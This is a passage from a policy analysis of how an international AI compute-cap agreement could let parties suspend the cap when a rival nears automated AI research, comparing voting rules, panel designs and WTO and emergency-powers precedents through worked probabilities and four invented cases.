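| Cap stays unless three vote to suspend | 30% fail to vote | 0.1% | 41% |
| Cap lifts unless three vote to keep it | Everyone votes | 5.2% | 97% |
| Cap lifts unless three vote to keep it | 30% fail to vote | 47% | 99% |

Stalling halves detection under the ordinary rule. Under the reversed default it hardly affects detection, but false alarms are more likely, with almost half of baseless claims succeeding. B's allies gain from staying away under the ordinary rule, while A's allies gain from it under the reversed default. Drafters who choose the reversed default should therefore make voting as easy as possible, for example through a secure remote vote with a named deputy for each party.

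The default can also work quickly. Under the Iran resolution, the joint commission's recommendations on certain nuclear trade took effect unless the Council rejected them within five working days. If a panel finding was ready on day 20 and C, D and E had five days to object, A could start on day 25. But five days is very little time to read a technical report, so this deadline would suit a small increase in the cap better than a large one.

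### How the WTO's rule against blocking failed

Trade law used a more extreme reversed default. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* removed that power through reverse consensus, which means the members must adopt a ruling unless they all agree not to. Adoption is almost automatic because the winner would also have to agree to reject the ruling. The same rule applies to setting up a panel and to authorising retaliation.

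Governments received a right of appeal in exchange for losing the right to block rulings. *Crisis at the WTO’s Appellate Body (AB)* (Danish and Kwa, 2019) quotes one scholar who calls the Appellate Body the quid pro quo for that loss. The body was to have seven members, with three hearing each case. But appointing them still required ordinary consensus, so any one government could block an appointment.

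The United States blocked some reappointments to the WTO's Appellate Body under President Obama, though WTO members later filled those seats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The WTO's Appellate Body*. It continued blocking appointments under Trump, and on 11 December 2019 the body no longer had the three members it needed to hear an appeal. The WTO cannot adopt a panel's ruling until any appeal is over, and the body cannot finish an appeal without members. A government that loses can therefore block the ruling by appealing, much as it could before 1995.

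The United States did this with the 2022 rulings on its steel and aluminium tariffs. In February 2026 it blocked a proposal to fill the Appellate Body's vacancies for the 95th time, and also appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits to the same empty body (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026). By 24 November, 132 members had made the proposal 102 times (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). Some members have agreed to send appeals in their disputes with one another to arbitration, but this does not bind other governments.

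The American complaints deserve some weight. The United States says the Appellate Body repeatedly ignored its 90-day deadline and created rights and obligations that WTO members had never agreed to. Reverse consensus had made the body's rulings nearly impossible to reject, so a dissatisfied government had few ways to object except by blocking appointments. If an AI panel's findings took effect automatically, the parties would need a legitimate way to correct the panel, such as a power to revise the standard it applies in future cases.

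The agreement would also need to protect the panel's membership. The sample clause allows no suspension without a finding from the panel, so B could block suspension by refusing to approve new members. If the cap instead lifted unless the panel rejected A's claim within seven days, A would have a reason to keep the panel empty. The WTO has a better rule for the temporary panels that hear disputes first. If the two sides can't agree on panellists within 20 days, either may ask the Director-General to appoint them. The AI agreement could apply a similar rule to every vacancy and keep retiring members in office until their successors arrive.

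### Expiry with rising majorities

Parties may agree more readily to start a suspension if they know it will be hard to continue. Ackerman (2004) proposed such a system for emergency powers after terrorist attacks. The executive could act alone for one week, or at most two if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months. Continuing it further would require a 60% majority for the next two months, 70% for the two after that and 80% from then on.

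Repeated votes force politicians to ask whether the state of emergency is still necessary, and because each renewal needs a larger majority than the last, a smaller and smaller minority can end it. Ackerman expected this to make the executive more careful from the start, since it would later need its opponents' votes. He also wanted opposition members to control the oversight committees and see every document, because people cannot judge a renewal on the government's account alone. In an AI agreement, the parties that voted against a suspension could likewise see all the evidence for renewing it.

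Percentage thresholds work badly with four voters because a simple majority, 60% and 70% all require three votes, while 80% requires all four. The drafters could instead require two votes to suspend the agreement for the first 30 days, three for the next 60 and four for anything longer. If the parties judged afresh at each vote with the same accuracy as before, they would start a needless suspension 5.2% of the time but renew almost none of them. They would start a suspension in 97% of real emergencies, but continue it past 30 days in 80% and past 90 days in only 33%.

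Rising majorities therefore make the parties more likely to restore the cap during a real emergency, and at the last stage a single ally of B is enough to restore it. Better evidence would reduce this danger, and the inspectors should have much more of it after 90 days. Ackerman designed his system for a different danger, because he thought terrorism would leave Western governments too strong in the long run, not too weak in the short run. Someone who thinks a party could never recover from B's breakthrough will want the required majority to rise more gradually.

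An expiry date also fails to end emergency rules if a majority can make them permanent. *Permanent Emergency* describes how the French parliament converted several emergency powers into ordinary law in 2017, just before they were due to expire. Parties to an AI agreement could do the same by amending the cap, which is another reason to set the highest voting threshold for a permanent increase.

### Delegating authority in advance

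The parties could take some decisions before the emergency, by authorising an official to act when a narrow, measurable event occurs. Germany's constitution gives a small joint committee of its two legislative chambers the power to declare a state of defence if parliament cannot convene, as Ackerman notes. For the AI agreement, the head of the inspectorate could raise the cap by a fixed amount for 30 days if either of these events occurred:

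- B's AI agents designed at least 80% of its experiments in two consecutive monthly reports.
- B shut the inspectors out of a major data centre for more than 72 hours.

The official would check only whether the event had happened. If this took one day instead of the 15 days in the timetable, A could finish restarting on day 41. If B's true distance from the threshold is again anywhere between 30 and 90 days, that would be fast enough 82% of the time instead of 58%. If the triggers covered 40% of real breakthroughs and the rest went through the ordinary vote, the overall figure would be 68%.

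Narrow triggers make the parties more likely to miss a breakthrough nobody foresaw, particularly if they come to treat the list as complete. B could also avoid setting off a trigger by keeping its reported figure at 79%. Measurable triggers can cause false alarms too, for example if a power failure keeps inspectors out for 72 hours. The panel could be allowed to cancel the increase within a few days, but making the official wait for its approval first would lose most of the time saved.

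## Drafting a clause and testing it on four cases

The parties could save time without giving A the final decision by letting it start preparing within days and requiring it to stop unless others confirmed its claim. The illustrative sample clause below applies that idea to the five-party example. It is not a recommendation from the literature, and drafters could change any of its numbers.

> 1. Any party may ask the independent panel to examine a developer. A request does not lift any limit.
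> 2. Any two parties may declare that another party (the "named rival") is close to automating AI research. They must give the panel all their evidence, including evidence against the claim.
> 3. For 14 days after a declaration, every party except the named rival may assemble chips and staff for a training run above the cap and may start that run, but no run may pass the cap in this period. Inspections continue.
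> 4. By day 7, the panel must give all parties its estimate, with reasons, of the probability that the claim is true.
> 5. The suspension lapses after day 14 unless three of the four parties other than the named rival confirm it. A confirmed suspension triples the cap for those four parties for 90 days.
> 6. After a lapse, the parties must undo their preparations within 14 days. No party may make another declaration on the same evidence.
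> 7. A party that makes a claim it does not believe, or withholds evidence against its claim, may not make a declaration for 12 months.

### Two votes to start and three to continue

As before, suppose each of the four parties other than B has an 80% chance of recognising a real breakthrough and a 10% chance of wrongly seeing one. The first stage misses a real breakthrough only if fewer than two parties see it. The chance that none does is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, and the chance that exactly one does is 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³, or 2.56%. The first stage therefore detects 97% of real breakthroughs. Its false-alarm rate, the chance that at least two parties wrongly see a breakthrough, is 1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or 5.2%.

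If the parties then vote on the same evidence, nobody has a reason to change their mind. The suspension continues only if at least three parties saw a breakthrough, so detection falls to 82% and false alarms to 0.4%. A single vote with a three-vote threshold would give the same results, although the first stage lets A start earlier. In 15% of real breakthroughs, exactly two parties see the danger and declare it, and the suspension then lapses.

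The second stage can help in those cases only if the panel finds something the parties did not already know. Suppose the parties follow the panel when they are split two against two. An "ordinary" panel here is as accurate as one party but has separate evidence. A panel with good access to B detects 95% of real breakthroughs and has a 2% false-alarm rate.

| What settles the second stage | False alarm | Detection |
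|---|---|---|
| The parties' original views | 0.4% | 82% |
| The parties, with an ordinary panel settling even splits | 0.9% | 94% |
| The parties, with a well-informed panel settling even splits | 0.5% | 97% |
| A well-informed panel alone | 0.1% | 92% |

### The choices and their strongest alternatives

If a single party could start the provisional stage, the parties would miss almost no breakthroughs, but 34% of reviews would produce a false alarm when there had been no breakthrough. With quarterly reviews, that is more than one false alarm a year, compared with about one every five years if two parties must declare. The best argument for letting one party declare alone is that it may be the only one with a source inside B. The clause partly addresses this by letting that party send in the panel.

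The provisional stage covers preparation because A needs that time most, and because a lapse leaves nobody with a model the agreement forbids. The drafters could instead allow somewhat larger runs immediately, under close supervision. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a comparable middle tier, in which training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring. Allowing larger runs immediately would be better if B were only days from the threshold, but A would keep whatever it had trained after a lapse.

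Seven days is very little time for a technical assessment. In November 2026, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, took 14 days to report on a set of mathematical results, even though Anthropic itself had handed them over. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) still left open how far the main attack might improve. The clause therefore requires an estimate rather than a verdict. If the panel had to start from nothing, a 14-day report within a 21-day provisional stage would be a sensible alternative. The panel would have a head start if it already had people inside B. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would adopt the idea too.

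The panel also needs something to measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. He published OpenAI's figures even though they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that laboratories rarely share such data. B could give its figures to the panel in confidence.

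But pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models that had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The panel should therefore also read B's research logs to see how much of the work its AI agents do.

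The suspension lapses by default because continuing a needless one could destroy the agreement. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a post by one of Plan A's authors, cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or significantly degrading within ten years. The post itself puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal at about 20%, with outcomes only slightly worse than those of a breakdown. These are rough guesses about a different agreement, but they are a reason to worry about the agreement breaking down as well as about missed breakthroughs.

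The strongest alternative is to make the panel's finding binding. Finke prefers that the parties agree on the terms for relaxing limits, but adds that agreement among a chosen subset could be enough, which is roughly what a three-vote rule provides.

Holding B to the old cap gives it a reason to expel the inspectors. As Astral Codex Ten describes, Plan A avoids this with a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together, at the same rate. B would find a shared increase much easier to accept, but B would then combine larger training runs with better methods than anyone else had, so A might see no point in declaring.

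The 12-month bar applies only to dishonesty. About half of all declarations would be wrong even if every party were honest, so barring anyone whose claim proved wrong would be simpler but would also punish honest mistakes. By the earlier figures, a one-year bar should deter A from declaring on a pretext that gains it only two weeks of preparation, but not on one that is likely to win the vote. The bar could also reduce detection at the first stage, from 97% to 90% if A lost its right to declare, and to 64% if C lost its right too.

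### How the comparison works

The four cases compare the specimen clause with three other rules. Under one of them, sole judgement, any party's declaration immediately triples the cap for everyone except B. Actual AI treaty drafts are more cautious. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), for example, lets each state decide for itself whether extraordinary events justify leaving, but the withdrawal takes effect only after six months.

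Day 0 is the day of the declaration under the sample clause. Under the four-of-five rule, all five parties vote 15 days after they receive the evidence. The binding panel has the 28 days that the sample clause allowed for an inspection and a finding. B always votes no, and A needs 20 days to restart the work it had stopped.

### A public release that proves less than it seems

B releases a model that does far better than any other on public tests, along with a chart showing that B's progress has become seven times faster. A and C conclude that AI is now doing B's research, and they declare a breakthrough on day 0.

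OpenAI's loss data led to a similar disagreement. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, reported that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) replied in *gw's Shortform* that much of the jump could be catching up, with OpenAI applying two years of ordinary human research at once after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. The chart alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

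In the invented case, A and C start assembling chips on day 1. By day 7, the panel has read B's research logs and puts the chance of a breakthrough at 10%. It found that B's staff designed nearly all the experiments and that several of their projects happened to finish together. On day 14 only A votes to confirm, so the suspension lapses. Nobody loses the right to declare, because A and C made an honest mistake.

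CIRG reached a similarly deflating conclusion about Anthropic's results, which included a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematical problem that underlies current American standards for quantum-resistant encryption. Breaking those standards with it would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. But CIRG also thought it reasonable to expect improvements soon. A panel that rejects a claim could allow for the same possibility by setting a date to look again.

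Sole judgement would have turned A's mistake into a 90-day suspension. The other two rules would have kept the cap and avoided the two weeks of needless preparation. The specimen clause is particularly weak on public releases, because A and C looked at the same chart and so their two signatures represented only one piece of evidence.

### A real breakthrough that B keeps secret

B's AI agents have begun to design most of its experiments, but B has told nobody.

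| Day | What happens | Days until B reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | A's source inside B reports the change | 52 |
| −4 | A asks the panel to examine B and hands over its evidence | 48 |
| 0 | C, after a confidential briefing from the panel, declares with A | 44 |
| 7 | The panel finds gaps in B's records and estimates a 70% chance of a breakthrough | 37 |
| 14 | A, C and D confirm the suspension, and E votes no | 30 |
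| 20 | A finishes restarting | 24 |

Under sole judgement, A could have started on day −8 and been ready on day 12. Under the four-of-five rule, E's vote would have kept the cap in place. A binding panel that received the evidence on day −4 would have reported on day 24, and A would have been ready on day 44, just as B reached the threshold.

The specimen clause works in this case only because C joins in. If each party had a 30% chance of noticing such a well-kept secret, at least two of the four would notice it 35% of the time. If a party that noticed it alone always brought in the well-informed panel, and a second party joined whenever the panel agreed, the chance of a declaration would rise to 74%. The right to request an examination would therefore more than double that chance, even though it lifts no limits.

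Real secrets can last much longer than eight days. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that both companies had used unreleased models "in recent months" to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government, but they withheld their methods and the exact dates. Cotra and colleagues date the acceleration in OpenAI's loss to February 2026, but OpenAI didn't publish the data until 22 November, about nine months later.

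*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a paused leader can safely delay if a follower secretly resumes work. Detecting the advance and restarting must together take less time than the follower needs to catch up. That time shrinks during the pause because both countries' computing power keeps growing. In Gan's illustrative scenario, it falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. A leader that took nine months to notice would have three months left to restart if the follower resumed work at the start of the pause, but none if it resumed a year later.

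If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in only 4.4 months from the start. The specimen clause saves a few weeks compared with a binding panel, while better inspections might save months. Gan also suggests response-time standards that change with the date. Here, that would mean shortening the deadlines as the agreement gets older.

### A real breakthrough by a party with allies

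On day 0, A and C declare with good evidence. B is 60 days from the threshold, and D and E buy most of their chips from B. On day 7 the panel puts the chance of a breakthrough at 95%. On day 14 D and E vote no anyway, and the suspension lapses. A and C cannot declare again without new evidence, so A has to break the cap, give notice of withdrawal or wait.

This is the specimen's worst failure. Under sole judgement, A would have been ready on day 20. A binding panel would have reported on day 28, and A would have been ready on day 48, still 12 days early. The four-of-five rule does even worse than the specimen because one ally can block it.

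With only one ally, B would find the specimen clause harder to stop. If E always votes no, then A, C and D must all vote to confirm. Relying on their own evidence, all three would do so in 51% of real breakthroughs. That would rise to 88% if the well-informed panel could persuade one of them that had missed the signs.

Drafters who expect two parties to side with B could reverse the default in clear cases. If the panel's estimate was 90% or higher, the suspension would continue unless three of the four voted to end it. D and E would then need A or C to join them. But if the panel made a serious mistake, A and one partner could keep a needless suspension in place. Because the parties would still decide the doubtful cases, they might accept this more readily than a binding panel.

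### A pretext from a party that is falling behind

A is well behind B and has just finished a data centre that it cannot fully use under the cap. A shows C a genuine message about B's project to automate research, but not a later one cancelling the project. C believes the claim, and A and C declare on day 0.

On day 2, the panel asks for A's whole file. By day 7, it has found the second message and put the chance of a breakthrough at 5%. C withdraws its support, and the suspension lapses on day 14. A loses its right to declare for 12 months, but C keeps its right because it acted honestly.

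Sole judgement would have given A 90 days under a tripled cap. The four-of-five rule and the binding panel would have given A nothing. The specimen clause gave A two weeks of preparation and perhaps some information about B, since the panel's reasons could reveal how B organises its research. The panel should leave technical details out of what it sends to competitors.

If A is always willing to declare, it can start a provisional suspension without a trick whenever C, D or E makes an honest mistake, which A can expect about once a year. The parties, voting on the same evidence, would let about nine in ten of these suspensions lapse. If C is also always willing to declare, A and C can start a provisional suspension on any new evidence, however slight, at least until the panel proves that one of them was dishonest.

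### Comparing the results

| Case | Specimen | Sole judgement | Four of five | Binding panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading public release | Two weeks of needless preparation | Needless 90-day suspension | Cap stays | Cap stays |
| Secret breakthrough | A is ready 24 days early | A is ready 32 days early | E blocks the suspension | A is ready just as B arrives |
| Breakthrough by a party with two allies | Suspension lapses | A is ready 40 days early | Allies block the suspension | A is ready 12 days early |
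| Pretext | Two weeks of preparation, then a bar on A | Needless 90-day suspension | Cap stays | Cap stays |

Under sole judgement, the agreement is suspended in all four cases, including the two where the breakthrough is false. Under the four-of-five rule, it is never suspended, even for the two real breakthroughs. The binding panel is the best of the four rules on these cases because it decides each one correctly, although only just in time for the secret breakthrough.

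That result assumes that the panel reads the evidence correctly. A binding panel only as accurate as one party would miss 20% of real breakthroughs and raise a false alarm in 10% of reviews where there was no breakthrough. Under the specimen clause, where the same panel would only break ties, these rates would be 6% and 0.9%. Drafters should therefore prefer a binding panel if they are confident of its access and independence and the parties will accept it. Otherwise the specimen clause is safer, provided that B does not have two dependable allies.

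### A checklist for judging a clause

1. Who raises the alarm, finds the facts, judges them, authorises the response, sets its scope and ends it? If the clause leaves any of these unclear, the most determined party will probably claim it.
2. If the rival and its closest ally always vote no, can the others still act? Repeat the test with two allies.
3. If the party that most wants the cap gone always votes yes, how many honest mistakes does it need?
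4. Does the panel have evidence that the parties lack, and can it see the accuser's whole file?
5. Do detection, decision and restarting together take less time than the rival needs? Will they still do so in two years?
6. What happens if nobody decides, or if a party refuses to fill a vacancy on the panel?
7. What does a party keep after a false alarm? A finished model is much harder to take back than a half-assembled cluster of chips.
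8. Would it be easier to accuse the rival of a breach, threaten to withdraw or amend the cap?
9. Does the condition cover advances in reinforcement learning and software as well as large training runs?

### Signs that the right is in the wrong place

After the agreement takes effect, its record can show whether declaring is too easy or too hard.

| Sign | Likely problem | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
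| Declarations often lapse | Declaring is too easy, or the parties share a bad source | Require separate evidence from each declarer |
| The same two parties always declare together | They have a common interest in lifting the cap | Require a third signature from one of the others |
| The panel reports a high probability, but votes follow alliances | Too few parties can block a suspension | Reverse the default for high estimates |
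| Parties hide chips or secretly train staff to restart | They do not expect the procedure to work in time | Shorten the deadlines and allow open preparation |
| Accusations of breach replace declarations | The exception is too burdensome | Require equally good evidence for both |

Even if all the parties are honest and vote on the same evidence, a declaration should lapse under the specimen clause about once every four or five years. Three lapses within two years would then have less than a 1% chance, so the parties would have good reason to investigate if that happened.

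A party can also legally prepare outside the procedure. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning and to spend the time finding better training methods. If every party moves its best researchers into work the cap does not cover, changing who may declare will not help much, and the parties should revise the cap.

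Several years without a declaration are hard to interpret. If reviews are quarterly and there is a 5% chance of a real breakthrough before each one, honest parties would still go five years without a declaration about 36% of the time. The parties could learn more from a drill in which the panel invents a breakthrough at one of them and times how long the others take to reach a vote.
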